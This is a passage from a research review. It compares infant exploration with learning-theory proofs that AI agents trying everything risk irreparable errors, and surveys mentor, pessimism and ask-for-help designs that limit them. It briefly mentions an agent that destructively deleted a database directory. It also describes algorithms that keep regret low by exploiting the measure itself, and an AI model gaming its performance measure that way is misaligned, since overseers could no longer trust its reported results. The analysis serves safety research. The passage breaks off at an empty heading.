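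There is some evidence that caution carries over from crawling to walking. *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants’ Avoidance Behaviour* (2020) tested 102 infants at the edge of a drop and at the edge of water. Among the 44 who could walk, avoidance was associated with how long they had crawled, not how long they had walked. The study compared different infants at a single time, whereas Adolph followed the same infants as they changed, so the infants who had crawled longer may have differed in other ways. Even if caution does carry over, crawling only helps infants adjust to walking more quickly, and they still need someone to catch them while they adjust.

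Toddlers also seem to be better at judging whether they will fall than how much it would hurt. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which Kari Kretch and Adolph had toddlers cross bridges over a small drop and a large one. The toddlers were as wary of falling into the small drop as the large one, whereas adults would be more cautious at the greater height. They did notice the difference, since those who refused to cross a very narrow bridge would climb down into the small drop but not the large one. Kretch and Adolph ask how an infant could know that a longer fall ends in a harder landing. An agent that has practised only where its mistakes do no damage likewise doesn't know how much damage they could do elsewhere.

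### Childhood as a protected period

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that childhood exists largely so that people can explore safely. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), she argues that children explore widely and adults use what they learned as children. She compares this to simulated annealing, a search method in computing that starts with large random jumps and gradually shifts to small improvements.

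While children explore, parents, grandmothers and others feed and guard them. Children need this support until at least 15, even in foraging societies, whereas chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven. A carer's presence may also encourage exploration. Gopnik describes an experiment in which young rats chose a cue that led to an electric shock over an uninformative one, especially when their mother was there. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in preschool children.

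*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2021) describes an experiment in which exploring could lead to losses. Players chose whether to put blocks on a machine that gave rewards for some and penalties for others. The 16 blocks had spots or stripes, in black or white, and only one combination, such as white stripes, led to a penalty. A player who loses on a white-striped block may decide that all striped blocks are bad. They will then avoid the black-striped ones too, and so never discover that those are rewarded.

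The 42 adults in the first study tended to fall into this trap, while children aged four to seven explored more and learned the rule better. In a later study, children predicted, as adults did, that a block resembling a bad one would lead to a loss, but they were more willing to try it anyway, so they weren't exploring because they expected to win. When the researchers gave children the kind of evidence that adults usually collect, the children drew the adults' conclusions, and adults given the children's kind of evidence drew the children's conclusions. Children still earned rewards less efficiently. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children’s Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI* reports that in another game, with ten grids and 25 clicks on each, children tried more of the squares but adults scored higher.

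Researchers dispute whether exploration declines with age. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) combined five studies of 432 children aged three to eleven who were playing with toys, opening envelopes or choosing science facts. Older children's play was more varied, and younger ones more often stuck with the same thing. This counts against a steady decline in exploration through childhood, although it leaves open how children compare with adults when mistakes have consequences. The answer makes little difference to safety, because a four-year-old has somebody to feed and guard them whether or not they explore more than a ten-year-old.

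### Which of these protections a machine has

A small robot can have a weak body, but a program has no equivalent. A delete command from an inexperienced agent with administrator's rights works just as well as one from an expert. Permissions are the closest thing an agent has to physical strength. Its operator decides which permissions it starts with and could keep them very limited.

Carers are harder to replace. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* cites mothers' reports that, for a while after babies start to crawl, they would fall off beds and staircases if nobody watched them closely. It is hard to say how many injuries supervision prevents. *Exploring Infant Fall Events Using Online Parenting Discussion Forums* found that a carer's attention had lapsed in three of five falls on stairs, but that is far too few cases to measure the effect. In one case, a parent put a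 book on a shelf and turned round to see that a four-month-old had rolled across the room and was falling down eight steps.

In one laboratory study, new walkers stepped over a 90 cm drop on half of the trials, and Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda say they would have been seriously hurt if an experimenter had not rescued them. The infants in Karasik and colleagues' experiment also relied on somebody to catch them, because their mothers' warnings often failed. For an agent, a written instruction to be careful is like a mother's warning, and a system that holds back a deletion until a person approves it is more like someone ready to catch the child. But an agent's mistakes can be harder to stop than a toddler's fall, which any adult can see coming in time to prevent. The agent may finish before its operator has read the command, and an operator who doesn't know what pg_xlog is may not recognize the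 danger.

Inherited dispositions protect some animals. Adolph notes that chicks and goats avoid a sheer drop without ever having fallen, while human infants need weeks of practice. Gopnik points out that chickens are born with elaborate but narrow abilities, which work best in a predictable environment. Designers can similarly build fixed rules into an agent, which will protect it from the dangers they thought of. The warnings in a language model's training text are also a kind of inheritance that a learner starting from scratch lacks.

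Slow growth gives a child's carers time to keep up. Months pass between sitting and walking, and a child has years of small accidents before it is strong enough to cause a big one. An operator, however, can give an agent a powerful new tool in an afternoon. The walking studies suggest that the time just after gaining a new ability is dangerous even for a learner that has behaved well so far. In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, Adolph advised people who design safety measures for infants to pay special attention to newly emerging skills. Operators could likewise retest an agent after each new tool, as Steunebrink wanted teachers to do after each stage of growth.

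Finally, one child's mistake doesn't usually spread to other children. If a toddler learns to climb over a stair gate, thousands of others do not learn it that night. Agents that share a model or a saved skill lack this protection. Unlike babies, they could all learn from one agent's accident, but only if somebody notices it and corrects the shared version in time.

### From infants to machines

We can't estimate from infants how often an AI agent will make a serious mistake. Adolph's explanation depends on muscles and balance, which a program doesn't have, so her results only give a reason to check whether an agent's caution carries over to a new setting. Singh and colleagues' altered terminal tasks are more direct evidence because they tested agents. Children and AI agents are also hard to compare because children often explore freely, while most AI research sets a goal. AIhub's *Exploring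 exploration* (2020) describes an attempt to address this by putting children and artificial agents in the same virtual 3D world.

To study infants, Ossmy and colleagues trained a simulated robot to walk along paths recorded from 75 infants at play. They varied the penalty for falling from zero to 100 times the usual amount. Across 12,500 simulations, the robots trained with no penalty walked farthest and best, and those with the largest penalty did worst. The advantage of training without a penalty was greater on paths the robot had never practised. Falling still had a downside at zero penalty, because it interrupted the walk and delayed the robot's next reward.

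The simulated robot could not break anything, including itself, and infants practise in conditions that are nearly as safe. An agent trained without punishment for its errors would have little reason to learn to avoid falling, even where a fall can ruin something. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that developers should stop punishing errors.

Even children are not fully protected. Three deaths per million would mean 300 deaths among 100 million infants. Each would be a disaster for one family, but humanity can survive a great deal of exploration by children because one child's death does not endanger the others. If any one of those falls could have killed everybody, a rate of three in a million would have been far too high.

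## Proofs that trial and error alone cannot be safe

Mathematicians have studied learners that start with no knowledge, have no one to protect them and can make permanent mistakes. They have proved that no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome for such a learner. They have also proved, under a fairly mild assumption, that a learner that explores thoroughly enough to be sure of eventually doing its best in any world will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

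### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose a learner faces a machine with two unmarked buttons. One leads to "heaven", where the learner receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads to "hell", where it receives 0 at every step. Only the first press counts, and the learner has no information about which button is which. Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of general-purpose learning agents, used essentially this example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

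In world A, the left button leads to heaven and the right one to hell. World B is identical except that the buttons are swapped. Until it presses a button, the learner observes the same things in both worlds, so it must press the left one with the same probability, p, in both. It goes to hell with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. Therefore, no algorithm can do better in the worst case than tossing a coin. More computing power wouldn't help, because the learner can find out which world it is in only by pressing a button, when it is too late to choose differently.

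### Regret

Theorists measure this kind of failure by regret. Suppose a policy π acts in a world μ for T steps and receives the reward r_t at step t. Its regret is

R(T) = max over π′ of E[r₁ + … + r_T | π′, μ] − E[r₁ + … + r_T | π, μ]

where E stands for the average over chance events. The first term is what the best policy for that world would earn, and the second is what the learner earns.

Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a class of problems is learnable if some algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The delivery agent that knew only a 20-minute route faces a learnable problem. It loses some minutes trying a few slow alternatives, but over thousands of deliveries the average loss becomes negligible. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that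 presses the left button has a regret of 0 in world A and T in world B. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of T/2 in both. The average regret per step is still a half after a million steps, so the problem isn't learnable.

### Three ways to assume the problem away

Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that an agent can recover from any error.

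The most direct way to do this is to assume that the agent can get from every state of the world to every other, which theorists call a communicating world. The agent can then get out of any bad state, so a mistake loses it only the time it takes to recover. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm for such worlds whose regret eventually grows only in proportion to log T, where T is the number of steps. Log T doubles between a thousand steps and a million. The algorithm works only in communicating worlds, and what any algorithm could achieve without that assumption remains an open question.

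Theorists can also assume that somebody resets the agent at regular intervals. If a reset comes every 100 steps, the agent in the Heaven or Hell problem loses at most 100 points, learns which button is right, and presses it from then on. This assumption is reasonable for a video game or a disposable copy of a server, but not for a company with only one order database and no backup.

The remaining way is to judge the agent only from the situation its errors have put it in. In hell every action earns 0, so no choice would be better than the agent's, and it gets a perfect score. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how misleading this can be. The paper takes any learner, picks an action that the learner has some probability p of choosing first, and constructs a world around that action. If the learner starts with it, the learner loses a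 point in every later round whatever it does. If the learner starts with any other action, it never loses a point.

The usual measure in that field keeps the learner's history fixed and calculates how much better some other action would have done in each round. No other action would have done better, so the learner's regret is zero. Arora and colleagues instead propose "policy regret", which compares the learner with what would have happened if it had acted differently from the start. Its policy regret is about pT, which grows linearly with T. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) later showed that the same actions can look good by one measure and terrible by the other.

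An agent could even exploit regret, the usual measure of its performance. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action which always makes every option bad in the next round, then repeats it forever. The algorithm keeps losing, but its regret stops growing because the alternatives look just as bad. Arora and colleagues also find algorithms with low policy regret for settings where the loss depends only on the last few actions. These algorithms repeat each action long enough for the effects of earlier ones to wear off, which doesn't help when an effect is permanent, such as the deletion of a database that can't be restored.

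### Why a thorough learner tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that simplifying assumptions often do little harm. For example, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often fails only slightly when the real noise is different. But an algorithm that assumes it can recover from anything may fail completely, because it ignores irreparable errors. They therefore dropped that assumption and asked what happens to an agent with a much more modest goal than low regret.

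The goal is asymptotic optimality. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value at a given moment is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on, with distant rewards counting for very little. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best value available from its present position shrinks to zero. This must hold in every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to make the gap shrink to zero on average over time, so it may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare. Neither standard counts past errors against the agent. Even an agent stuck in hell, where no action can improve its rewards, meets both, because its value equals the best still available.

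*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had already presented an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, so its probability of exploring falls towards zero, but it never stops exploring entirely. For example, an agent that explored with probability 1/t at step t would explore on average about 14 times in its first million steps and only about seven more times by its billionth, but it would always explore again eventually.

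The 2020 proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to behave like this. Suppose a factory robot keeps returning to a control room with a red button and, after nine disappointing presses, decides never to press it again.

1. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the tenth press, after which it gives the maximum reward forever.
2. The robot never makes a tenth press, so it observes the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
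3. In the second world, pressing the button has a value of 1 every time the robot is in the control room. The robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin.
4. The gap therefore never closes, and the robot is not asymptotically optimal in the second world.
5. The second world is computable if the real one is, so an asymptotically optimal robot would have to do well there too. Such a robot must therefore press a tenth time, and by the same reasoning an eleventh, and so on forever.

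The same argument works for any plan that a program could carry out in a fixed number of steps, as long as the situation in which the plan could start keeps recurring. It holds however implausible the second world is, because the agent must do well in every computable world and nothing it has seen rules this one out.

Step 3 relies on the "No Heaven" assumption, that no course of action in the real world has a value approaching 1. If the robot were already getting almost the maximum reward all the time, it could find nothing better in the second world. The assumption still allows the robot to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as other rewards regularly pull the value down. This seems reasonable for an agent in the real world, where something is usually imperfect. Its operators could deliberately break the assumption by promising it almost the maximum reward forever, but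 the agent could then stop exploring and more or less stop changing its behaviour. However, Inq and the other best-known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even when the assumption is false.

Suppose each press has at least some fixed chance ε of causing an explosion that destroys the robot. The probability that the robot survives n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. If the robot can always get back to the button, the explosion happens with probability 1. The theorem extends this result to any event. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or loses access to it, meaning that it eventually stops returning to recognisable situations where a fixed plan would have at least a fixed chance of causing the event. The conclusion is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, which may still have occasional chances to cause the event,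 but not in any steady share of its time.

### What "destroyed or incapacitated" means

The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues leave destruction undefined because the proof works for any definition. Destruction could mean that the agent's reward is 0 forever or that its actions no longer affect anything it observes.

If the agent escapes destruction, it must have reached a position where it can no longer destroy itself, even if it tries. Cohen and colleagues call this being incapacitated. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself. But a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer do so. They point out that staff at mental hospitals know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.

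For other events, an operator may want the agent to lose access. Suppose the event is "the last copy of the customers' orders disappears". If the operator keeps a backup where the agent can never reach it, the agent loses access to that event but stays almost as useful. Under the theorem, a thorough learner therefore need not cause every imaginable disaster, but its experience and good judgement will not protect anything that stays within its reach forever.

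Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation with Inq and two other agents of this type in a grid of 100 cells, some of which dispensed a reward of up to 1 per step. Each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The agents began with the belief that any cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a reward dispenser or a trap, so the expected loss from entering an unknown cell far exceeded the expected gain. They explored anyway until they fell into traps. The researchers averaged only 20 runs and had to approximate the agents' planning, but the simulation shows that this kind of curiosity can ruin an agent in finite time.

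### How small risks compound

Small risks accumulate over many steps for any agent, whether or not it is asymptotically optimal. If an agent avoids an irreparable error with probability 1 − ε at each step, its chance of avoiding one for n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000, it would need to be safe with probability 0.99999 at each step, a hundredfold reduction in risk.

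An agent that learns from experience should become safer over time, but its risk has to fall quickly enough. Suppose exploring is always fatal and the agent explores with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Its chance of surviving n steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which equals 1/(n + 1), or about one in a thousand after 1,000 steps. If it explores with probability 1/(t + 1)² instead, its chance of survival never falls below a half. But such an agent will only ever explore a few times, so it cannot be asymptotically optimal. Operators therefore need to know how quickly an agent's exploration declines.

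### Ways to escape the theorem

The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable world, whereas people rule out a great many. As a child, one of the theorem's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. In effect, he sensibly gave up asymptotic optimality to stay alive.

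Prior knowledge protects an agent only if it is correct. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Whatever AIXI does first, there is a possible world in which that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven.

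Prior beliefs can also make an agent far too cautious. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a strong belief that the world will punish the agent forever if it departs from a certain policy. An agent with this belief may never explore, and so never discover that the belief is false. Leike gives the example of an agent whose task is to predict a string of zeros and ones. If the policy it believes it must follow gets only every third digit right, the agent will stick to it, although guessing at random would get half right. Sticking to the policy keeps the agent out of unknown traps but also prevents it from learning its task.

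Another way to avoid the problem is to give the agent a weaker goal. AIXI only tries to maximise the reward it expects, so it may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two levers. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never gives anything. The agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the second lever never gives a reward, and it discounts rewards by 10% for each step of delay. At first, trying the second lever once is worth 0.5875 to the agent, so it explores. But if it tries that lever at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so it never tries the lever again, even if the lever starts giving rewards at step 101.

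Cohen and colleagues think this behaviour is reasonable given the alternative, but it doesn't make the agent safe. Suppose the heaven-or-hell machine had a third button that reliably gave a reward of 0.3 at every step. An agent that thinks each of the other two is equally likely to lead to heaven or hell expects 0.5 from either, so it would turn down the safe button and accept a 50% chance of hell. To choose the safe button, it would have to give more weight to avoiding the worst outcome than to its average reward. Alternatively, it could leave exploration to a trusted mentor, as Cohen and colleagues propose.

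The theorem also doesn't predict when an agent will be destroyed. Leike points out that asymptotic optimality concerns only the limit, so it doesn't depend on what the agent does in any finite number of steps. An asymptotically optimal agent could do nothing for a billion steps and then start exploring. If its operator switches it off after a year, the theorem doesn't predict whether it will have been destroyed by then. The proof is therefore weak evidence about early mistakes in particular. The Heaven or Hell problem is much more relevant to them, because its irreparable error can come on the first step.

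### Blank learners and trained models

A blank learner is the closest thing people might actually build to the agent in the theorem, because it can rule out so little. But practical learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to master every computable world, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to them, though it does limit what their designers can promise. If a company guaranteed that its blank learner would eventually do its best anywhere, it would also be guaranteeing that the learner would keep trying everything it could. To avoid this, the company would need to offer a weaker guarantee, build in some knowledge or keep dangerous things permanently out of reach.

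A trained model falls outside the theorem more clearly. Its training lets it dismiss many possible worlds, and it isn't committed to deleting a database once more in case that brings a large reward. But it faces a small version of the Heaven or Hell problem whenever it has to choose between two commands that its training gives it no way to tell apart. The agent that emptied pg_xlog was in a different and perhaps worse position, because its false belief gave it no reason to hesitate. No proof can establish how often this will happen, so experiments such as Singh and colleagues' altered terminal tasks are needed.

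Risk also compounds across tasks for trained models. Suppose better training cuts a model's risk of an irreparable error from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 10,000. If its operators respond by increasing its workload from 1,000 tasks to 10,000, the chance of at least one such error stays at about 63%.

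## Proofs of what a mentor, caution or abstention can guarantee

The learner in the Heaven or Hell problem has nobody to ask and must press one of the buttons. Theorists have proved that an agent can do much better if it has a mentor, plans for the worst case or is free to do nothing. Some of the assumptions behind these proofs are hard to meet in practice.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

After proving that a thorough explorer ends up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, with some probability, Mentee lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

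To decide when to ask, Mentee tracks its beliefs about which world it is in and about how its mentor behaves. It estimates how much those beliefs would change if it handed over control for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to ask. Suppose the mentor keeps pulling a lever that pays out at some unknown rate. The expected gain in knowledge from another pull is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pulls so far, so after 1,000 pulls it is about a tenth of what it was after 100.

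Mentee's probability of asking falls to zero, and its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. Both guarantees hold in any computable world, provided that the mentor's real policy is among those Mentee considers and that Mentee gives little weight to the distant future. The probability of asking falls to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If that probability kept returning to 1%, Mentee would have to keep expecting to learn something substantial, and it would eventually learn more than there was to learn. Once the probability has fallen, Mentee can predict the results of copying its mentor as well as the results of its own plan, so it would notice if copying were better.

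Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the trap-filled grid that ruined Inq. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, the two similar agents and the mentor, and it asked the mentor on only about 6.7% of steps. It could beat the mentor by returning to a reward dispenser that the mentor would have wandered away from.

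Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts for itself, it may still generalise badly and destroy itself. The agent in the disk-space example was sure that pg_xlog held only old messages. If Mentee were equally sure, it would expect to learn little by asking its mentor and would probably empty the directory. Both guarantees also concern only the long run, so they don't limit how many mistakes Mentee makes early on.

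### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is also cautious when it acts for itself. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. If β is 0.95, the agent lists possible worlds, starting with those it considers most probable, until their combined probability exceeds 95%. It then finds how each plan would do in the listed world that is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the best result.

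Suppose an agent is deciding whether to empty pg_xlog. It gives 90% of its belief to a world where the directory holds old messages and 6% to a world where emptying it ruins everything, and spreads the other 4% over stranger possibilities. If β is 0.8, the list needs only the first world, so the agent empties the directory. If β is 0.95, the list must also include the second world, where emptying the directory earns nothing, so the agent does something else.

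The pessimistic agent asks its mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent's own cautious plan, or when every plan would earn zero reward in the worst case. As with Mentee, the probability of asking falls to zero and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

The agent also has a safety guarantee, and the proof uses nearly the same argument as the destruction theorem, in reverse. A thorough learner had to keep pressing the red button because it couldn't rule out a twin world in which the next press led to heaven. Here, the twin world is identical to the real one until some event happens, after which every reward is zero. Until the event happens, the agent's observations fit both worlds equally well, so it can't rule out the twin without also ruling out the real world. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers,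 and any action that would cause the event has a worst case of zero.

The probability that the agent never causes the event before its mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the agent's initial belief in the twin world. This covers the agent's whole life, including its first step, so it applies to early mistakes. Designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. The event only has to be simple enough for a program of limited complexity to recognise. But the protection ends once the event has happened. If the mentor ever deletes a live database, the theorem no longer says that the agent won't.

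This guarantee requires the agent to be extremely cautious. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999, and an agent that takes nearly every conceivable world seriously will find very few plans acceptable. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the agent's belief in the true world and its twin. In an online post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen says that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that it isn't clear how useful an agent pessimistic enough to trust would be.

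No one knows how to run the agent either, except with a very simple set of possible worlds. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a newer agent that returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty shows that pursuing reward is risky. Its regret compared with the best of several mentors grows more slowly than the number of steps, and while acting for itself, it doesn't trigger any given simple event before a mentor has. Computable approximations of this design also remain future work.

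### An advisor who never enters a trap

Vanessa Kosoy, then an independent researcher, made stronger assumptions and obtained a bound on regret in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state its probability of taking the best long-term action is greater than some small ε. A sane advisor could still choose badly, though never ruinously, 99% of the time.

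The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals it picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones, and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. It keeps updating its beliefs and drops hypotheses that become too improbable.

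If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its total regret grows in proportion to H^(3/4) and its number of delegations in proportion to H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent planning a million steps ahead would delegate about 32 times. The agent compares well with the best possible policy, whereas Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor.

However, both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply them by 1,000. Even ignoring the other factors, the worst-case bound on regret is then uninformative unless the agent plans at least about a trillion steps ahead. The proof also requires finite numbers of states and actions. An agent on a real server will rarely see exactly the same state twice, so it can't rely on having watched the advisor in each one.

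### The chance of avoiding every catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted a guarantee that would hold for infinitely many situations without requiring beliefs about whole worlds. Their agent judges how similar the current situation is to earlier ones in which it asked its mentor for help.

At each step t, the agent observes a situation xₜ, which is a list of n numbers, and either takes an action aₜ or asks. Let s(x, a) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, assuming that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the chances at each step:

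s(x₁, a₁) × s(x₂, a₂) × … × s(x_T, a_T)

Multiplying an agent's chances of getting through each step reflects the danger better than averaging them. If the chances on three steps are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5, the average is 0.83, but the agent's chance of getting through all three is only 0.49.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as T grows, whereas in most learning theory only the average loss per step has to. An agent facing a longer task must therefore be more careful from the start. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes s, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

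### When old advice still applies

Those answers are useful only if advice about one situation tells the agent something about others. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. The assumption of local generalisation is that for any two situations x and x′,

|s(x, m(x)) − s(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The terms have the following meanings:

- x is the present situation, and x′ is an earlier one in which the agent asked.
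- s(x, m(x)) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent does what the mentor would do now.
- s(x, m(x′)) is the chance if the agent reuses the mentor's earlier answer.
- ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations.
- L is a constant that limits how quickly advice becomes unreliable as that distance grows.

If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the old advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

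Whether the assumption holds depends on how situations are described in numbers. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a description that records only size puts two very different cases close together, while a better one would put them far apart. The folder pg_xlog is close to a folder of old messages if the agent compares names, but far from it if the agent compares what the database needs after a crash. The agent must be able to measure the distance to the nearest relevant situation, but it needn't know L or have the full description.

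### Why asking rarely can be disastrous

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation can't guarantee the safety of an agent that asks its mentor too rarely. For any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The interval is divided into many equal sections. In each section one action is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, but which one is safe varies unpredictably between sections. The danger is zero at the edges of a section and rises towards the middle as fast as local generalisation allows. The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

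With L equal to 1 and 10,000 sections, a wrong choice has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and half that on average. An agent that asks 100 times in a million steps can learn the right action in at most 100 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 495,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is then about four in a million. The agent could avoid this by asking once in every section, but as tasks get longer, the number of sections in the proof grows faster than the number of questions the agent asks.

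### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar situations

This construction requires a mentor whose policy becomes more complicated as the task gets longer. The positive result excludes such mentors because it assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows, and that this class is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class of policies that delete files older than some threshold has VC dimension 1. For any single file, some policy deletes it and another keeps it, but for two files of different ages, no policy deletes the newer and keeps the older. The result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are random enough not to concentrate on a tiny region.

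If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the result instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many wrong predictions an adversary can force on the best learner. Threshold policies have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can always ask about another age between the oldest file the learner knows to keep and the youngest it knows to delete.

The algorithm works as follows:

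1. The agent replaces the class with a finite list of representative policies and gives each the same weight.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, whatever the situation. It then lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. If it has not asked, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and sees which action that policy proposes.
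4. It finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If this is too far away, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the distance check limits how bad each mistake can be. For a million steps in one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most about one in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, so the agent's regret is about 0.01. It asks about 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps. Over T steps in n dimensions, regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 1)) and the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)), so both regret and the rate of asking approach zero as T increases.

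This design is well suited to preventing early mistakes. At first the agent has no stored situations, so every situation is unfamiliar and it asks the mentor. It acts alone only when the mentor has already recommended the same action in a similar situation.

### Earning rewards as well as avoiding disaster

An agent that avoids disaster may still be useless, so the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, adds rewards. The agent's actions now determine which state it reaches next, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the agent. Its regret is the gap between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent permanently stuck in a bad state gets no credit for acting as well as it can there.

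The proof has three stages. The first converts an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every step into one that asks for it only occasionally. The second adds the distance check, so that the algorithm avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

That last claim holds even though in many worlds an agent could avoid catastrophe by sitting still. The algorithm observes only states and the mentor's answers, never the risks, so its guarantee applies to every s that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose an s that reflects how far the agent's actions take it from the states the mentor would reach. An agent that rarely strays from those states earns rewards similar to the mentor's. If R is the agent's total loss of safety compared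 with the mentor, its regret in rewards is at most (T + 1) × R.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, both the total regret and the number of questions are at most T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Dividing by T gives an average regret of T to the power −1/(2n + 2). This shrinks to zero for any n, but very slowly when n is large:

| Dimensions (n) | Average regret after a million steps | Steps needed for an average regret of 0.1 |
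|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |

The same figures apply to the share of steps on which the agent asks. After a million steps, it would have asked on at most about 3% of them in one dimension and 53% in ten. An agent may do better in practice, but the guarantee is weak because the agent must collect answers throughout the space of situations, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with its dimension. Even a description of a terminal screen has far more than ten dimensions.

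Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting the agent with a set of examples could significantly improve the bounds, since it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking the mentor. A trained model already has a similar set, although its examples come from many people, some of whom gave bad advice.

### Abstaining without a mentor

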